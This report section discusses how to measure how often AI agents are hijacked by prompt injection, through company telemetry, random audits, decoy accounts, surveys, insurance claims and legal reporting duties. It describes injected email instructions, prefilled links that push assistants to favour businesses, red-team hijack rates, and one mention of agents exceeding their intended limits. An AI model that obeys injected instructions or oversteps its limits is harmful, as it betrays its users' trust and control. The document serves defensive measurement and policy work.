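Reports of attacks also need to record the agent's permissions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a report on a hijacked agent should contain. It recommends recording both the tools the agent could use and the ones it did use, because the two can differ widely. Without both, nobody could tell whether the permission to send mail played a part in a hijacking.

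### What existing counts measure

Vulnerability databases count flaws, whether or not anyone exploits them, and web scans count attempted attacks. Police and agency figures on AI crime mostly count attacks that criminals carry out with AI, and the victims of those attacks may not have an agent.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the best-known database of AI incidents, which it defines as events in which an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the OECD finds these incidents by following reputable news media, so the database misses any hijacking that no journalist reports.

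The monitor also lists hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* describes a product launch, which is classed as a hazard because users might lose money. Its *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) covers OpenAI's statement that injection may never be fully solved. Neither entry reports any harm. Such entries can be useful warnings, but their number may rise only because journalists are writing more about agents.

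### What the companies already record

The companies that run agents hold the best data. OpenAI says its automated systems continuously scan for injection attempts and block them. Google notifies people when its Gemini assistant has blocked a suspicious email or document. Since July 2026, a Microsoft filter has checked customers' email for injected instructions and quarantined the clearest cases (Microsoft, 2026). Meta's Muse also has classifiers that look for injection, but Sheasha writes that only limited data leaves each user's virtual machine, so Meta may have less centralized data than its rivals. Nobody has a central record of attacks on OpenClaw, which runs on its owners' computers.

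These systems mainly record attempts that the defences caught. A successful attack has usually got past those defences, so the number of compromises can't be worked out from the number of blocked attempts. The number of blocked attempts can also rise because the defences have improved, even if attackers have changed nothing.

Automated monitoring also misses ordinary failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents weren't specifically attacks, and a hijacked agent is probably harder to notice than a broken service.

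OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft have all published relevant material, but none seems to have published the share of real sessions that were compromised.

Microsoft has come closest to publishing data on attempts. Over 60 days, it examined links in email that open an AI assistant with a request already filled in. It found 50 distinct requests from 31 real businesses, all trying to promote themselves by making the assistant remember them favourably. Microsoft did not report how many people clicked on the links or how many assistants followed the requests.

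Microsoft publishes totals for older kinds of fraud. In the first quarter of 2026, it counted about 10.7 million attacks in which a fraudster used email to deceive a business, often by posing as a colleague or supplier. A similar quarterly count of emails containing injected instructions would be much more useful than the examples available now, though it would still only count attempts.

Google and Anthropic publish more about tests. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google measures the "real-world impact" of a defence by simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with the defence on and off. This is a sensible way to compare defences, but the attacks are Google's own. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic gave professional testers ten tries in each of 129 web environments, and that 31.5% of their attempts hijacked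 Claude Opus 4.8 before safeguards were switched on. Like Google's simulations, this test did not measure attacks by criminals.

Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as optimistic that responding quickly to new attacks can "materially reduce real-world risk over time". If that is right, live data should show compromises per million sessions falling after the company's updates, or at least rising more slowly than attempts. OpenAI has said that most of the attacks it knows of fail, but it hasn't said how many there were or how many succeeded.

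### When false alarms outnumber attacks

A company can't learn how common attacks are just by counting its detector's alarms, because most of them may be false. Suppose one session in a million is compromised, and the detector catches 90% of compromised sessions but wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000. Among a million sessions, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones.

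With ten million sessions a day, that makes nine true alarms and 10,000 false ones. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the company would need about 100 full-time reviewers. Publishing the raw number of alarms instead would overstate the number of attacks about a thousandfold.

In principle, the company could subtract the expected false alarms:

true rate = (share of sessions flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

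But the formula works only if the company knows the false alarm rate extremely well. If the company believes the rate is 1 in 1,000 and it is really 1.01 in 1,000, the formula gives about 12 compromises per million sessions instead of one. When compromises are this rare, someone has to look at the flagged sessions.

In February 2026, Microsoft saw a surge in emails flagged by a rule meant to detect hidden AI instructions. It had already adjusted the rule because the first version flagged messages with certain harmless emojis. The rule flagged about 21,000 messages on 8 February, more than 1.3 million the next day, and over 2.3 million on the peak day that week. When Microsoft (2026) examined a sample, it found no hidden instructions to an AI system. Nearly all of the messages belonged to a phishing campaign that used a similar trick to get past spam filters. Someone who saw only the daily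 counts could reasonably have concluded that mass attacks on email assistants had begun.

### What a random audit could establish

A random audit avoids much of this difficulty. A company would draw sessions at random, run a detector over them and have people check whatever it flagged. In a sample of a million sessions, the detector from the previous example would raise about 1,000 alarms. One person could check them in about two working weeks, at five minutes each.

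Suppose, in a second invented example, that an audit of a million sessions finds no compromises. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for test results, the upper bound on the true rate is 3 per million at 95% confidence, or 30 compromises a day if there are ten million sessions a day. If the detector misses half of all compromises, the upper bound doubles.

| Sessions audited, none found compromised | Upper bound per million sessions | Allowed per day among 10 million sessions | Allowed if the detector misses half |
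|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 300 | 600 |
| 1 million | 3 | 30 | 60 |
| 10 million | 0.3 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 million | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |

Even the audit of a million sessions would greatly narrow the range of plausible rates. The two invented scenarios for Muse at the start of this report imply 0.2 and 200 compromises per million sessions. The audit would almost certainly find some compromises in the second scenario and probably none in the first. If it found four, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1 to 10 per million, which is wide but far narrower than the present range of opinion.

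The detector's catch rate needs a separate test. Auditors could add sessions from attack demonstrations to the sample without telling the reviewers which they were, then count how many the reviewers found. This would show how well the process catches known kinds of attack, but less about how well it catches new ones. The persuasive messages that OpenAI considers most effective are probably also the hardest to recognise afterwards.

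Attacks also come in bursts. A criminal who finds a working injection may use it on thousands of people in a weekend, so a sample from one quiet week could miss the attacks. Sampling a few thousand sessions every day for a year would be more likely to catch them. Measuring the rate separately for each permission group also requires a larger audit. If a million sessions divide evenly into ten groups and none contains a compromise, the upper bound for each group is 30 per million.

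Auditors could save effort by checking only sessions in which an agent read a stranger's text and then sent something to a new recipient. Suppose these make up 2% of all sessions, another invented figure. Finding no compromises in a million such sessions would put the upper bound for this kind of compromise at 0.06 per million sessions overall, or less than one a day if there are ten million sessions a day. The audit would still miss other harm, such as deleted files or a biased recommendation.

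Privacy is a more serious obstacle than cost, because the reviewers would be reading people's mail. The Frontier Model Forum lists privacy-preserving monitoring as an open research problem for agents. A company could ask for volunteers, but they may be more careful than average or connect fewer accounts. Logs may also be deleted before anyone needs them. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months where its logging rules apply, and that an attacker who plants instructions gradually may go unnoticed for longer than that.

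### Decoys, surveys and claims

Outsiders can't audit a company's sessions, but they can collect other evidence.

| Source | What it would count | Who would hold the data | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy accounts | Attempts, and compromises of the decoys | Researchers | Decoys attract bulk attacks, not targeted ones |
| Victim surveys | Losses that people noticed | Survey organisations | People miss some losses and wrongly blame agents for others |
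| Fraud and insurance claims | Money that people tried to recover | Banks, card issuers and insurers | Leaked data and small payments rarely lead to a claim |

A decoy is a made-up person with a mailbox, a plausible history and an agent. Researchers put false bank details or passwords in the account and watch whether anyone uses them. They know what the agent should be doing, so they would get few false alarms. Decoys would be especially valuable for email, which web archives don't cover. Irarrázaval's OpenClaw trial had some of these features, but the agent's address was public and strangers were invited to attack it, so the number of attempts doesn't show how common attacks normally are.

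The main weakness of decoys is their small scale. In the milder Muse scenario, one session in 100,000 meets an attack and one attack in 50 succeeds. A thousand decoys running one session a day would meet an attack every 100 days and be compromised about once every 14 years. In the harsher scenario, they would meet ten attacks a day and be compromised once every five days. Decoys could therefore reveal that attacks had become common but could hardly measure a low rate of compromise. They would also need to look like real people to attackers who buy lists of addresses, which is difficult for an account with no friends or purchases.

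A survey can reach users who don't appear in any company's logs, such as OpenClaw owners. But it has the same false-alarm problem as a detector. Suppose one agent owner in 10,000 has lost something through a hijacking, and one in 100 wrongly believes they have. A survey of 10,000 owners would find about one real victim and 100 people who are mistaken. Follow-up interviews could settle some of these cases if people had kept their agents' records. Even if a survey of that size found no victims, the upper bound on the rate would be three in 10,000, or 3,000 of the ten million people who have set up Muse.

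Claims are better evidence of harm because somebody has documented a loss and asked for the money back. To count attacks on agents, a bank would need to ask whether an AI agent had made or recommended the payment. Even then, it might misclassify some cases. If a hijacked agent gives its owner a false summary of an invoice and the owner approves the payment, the bank sees a payment that the customer authorised. Claims would also undercount small losses, because few people would dispute a charge of $3, the price of the fake software licence that Zscaler found.

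### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could reveal cases that companies would prefer to keep quiet. But the reporting duties that exist in 2026 will probably uncover few hijacked personal agents, mostly because they apply only when there is serious harm.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that only harm triggers this duty. If a stranger takes over an agent but causes no harm that the Act recognises, the provider doesn't have to report it under this article.

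The timing also limits what reports under Article 73 can show for now. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. An agent that mostly handles mail and shopping may not count as high-risk. Companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities, which could at least put those reports in one place.

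Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and a code of practice describes how they should report incidents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the Act explicitly requires authorities to intervene only when a serious incident involves a high-risk system. For incidents with models, the European Commission decides whether to intervene. The Act also gives citizens no right to sue, which removes one way for details of an attack to become public, though victims may be able to sue under other laws.

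California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition, which New York has also adopted, covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an emptied bank account would normally be far below the threshold. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the only part of the Californian definition that applies without confirmed harm concerns models that deceive their own developers.

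Many other places have no such duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious-incident reporting. It found provisions that require or recommend some form of reporting in 27 and confirmed that there were none in the other 78. Australia and the United Kingdom had two provisions each.

A better reporting requirement for measuring how common attacks are would cover both compromises and near misses, such as an injected instruction that got past the model and failed only because the user refused to approve the action. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely used system for collecting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. Companies would also have to report how many sessions they ran, because a rate can't be calculated from a list of incidents alone.

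### Why the data stay private

A company that looks hard for compromises will find more of them than a company that doesn't, and publishing the count will make its product seem less safe. The figures could also help victims sue, and could show attackers which methods work. Companies do sometimes disclose embarrassing failures. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have published accounts of their own agents going beyond their intended limits and gaining access to outside systems. But one incident is easier to explain to customers than a rate they can compare with a competitor's.

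Companies that sell security products have an incentive to report large numbers of blocked attacks, because those numbers advertise their filters. This may help explain why counts of attempts are easier to find than counts of compromises. Microsoft sells both an assistant and the filter that protects it, so it has reasons to publish how many attacks were blocked but not how many succeeded.

A better reason for secrecy is that a detailed report can expose a user's private messages or a company's trade secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of such leaks leads to under-reporting. They suggest using broad categories instead of free text, with enough cases in each to keep anyone from being identified. Rare attacks could be hard to report this way, since a category with two victims may be too small to publish. Combining data from several companies would help fill such categories.

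Aviation shows that people will report mistakes under the right conditions. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reports, remove identifying details, and generally protect the person reporting from punishment. Under a similar scheme for agents, an independent body could collect the figures and publish them for all companies on the same day, using the same definitions, so no company would have to publish first. Attackers would still have an incentive to tamper with an agent's records or design attacks that the reporting system misses, so the body would need audits as well as reports.

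### Which results would change each view

The claim that the problem is unsolved is about what a determined attacker can do, so a very low rate of compromise would not refute it. Better evidence against it would be a product with broad permissions that resisted independent attackers for many months, including attackers using new techniques. Live data could add to this evidence if attempted attacks rose sharply but compromises did not. The claim that safety depends on limiting permissions is easier to test. If agents with narrow permissions suffered as many serious losses per million sessions as agents with broad ones, limiting permissions would look much less useful.

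If an audit found a rate near 200 per million, or if decoy mailboxes received injected emails every week, it would be very hard to maintain that the practical risk is low. The case for low risk would become much stronger if attempts stayed rare for another year or two while millions more people connected their mail and payment accounts to agents. Critics could then no longer attribute the lack of known victims to agents being new.

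Judging layered defences requires the number of attempted attacks as well as the number of compromises. If an audit finds one compromise in a million sessions, and those sessions encountered 10,000 attacks, the defences stopped nearly all of them. If there were only ten attacks, one in ten got through, and the compromise rate was low mostly because attacks were rare. Records of which barrier stopped each attack would also show whether the barriers fail independently, an assumption behind the case for combining them.

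The size of losses also matters. Suppose an agent saves its user $2.40 of time a day, as in the earlier example, and runs one session a day. If a compromise costs $200, the average user still benefits unless more than about 12,000 sessions per million are compromised. If a compromise costs $20,000, the limit falls to 120 per million. People who accept the risk because agents are useful should change their minds at a much lower rate of compromise if losses are large, and at an even lower one if nobody compensates the victims.
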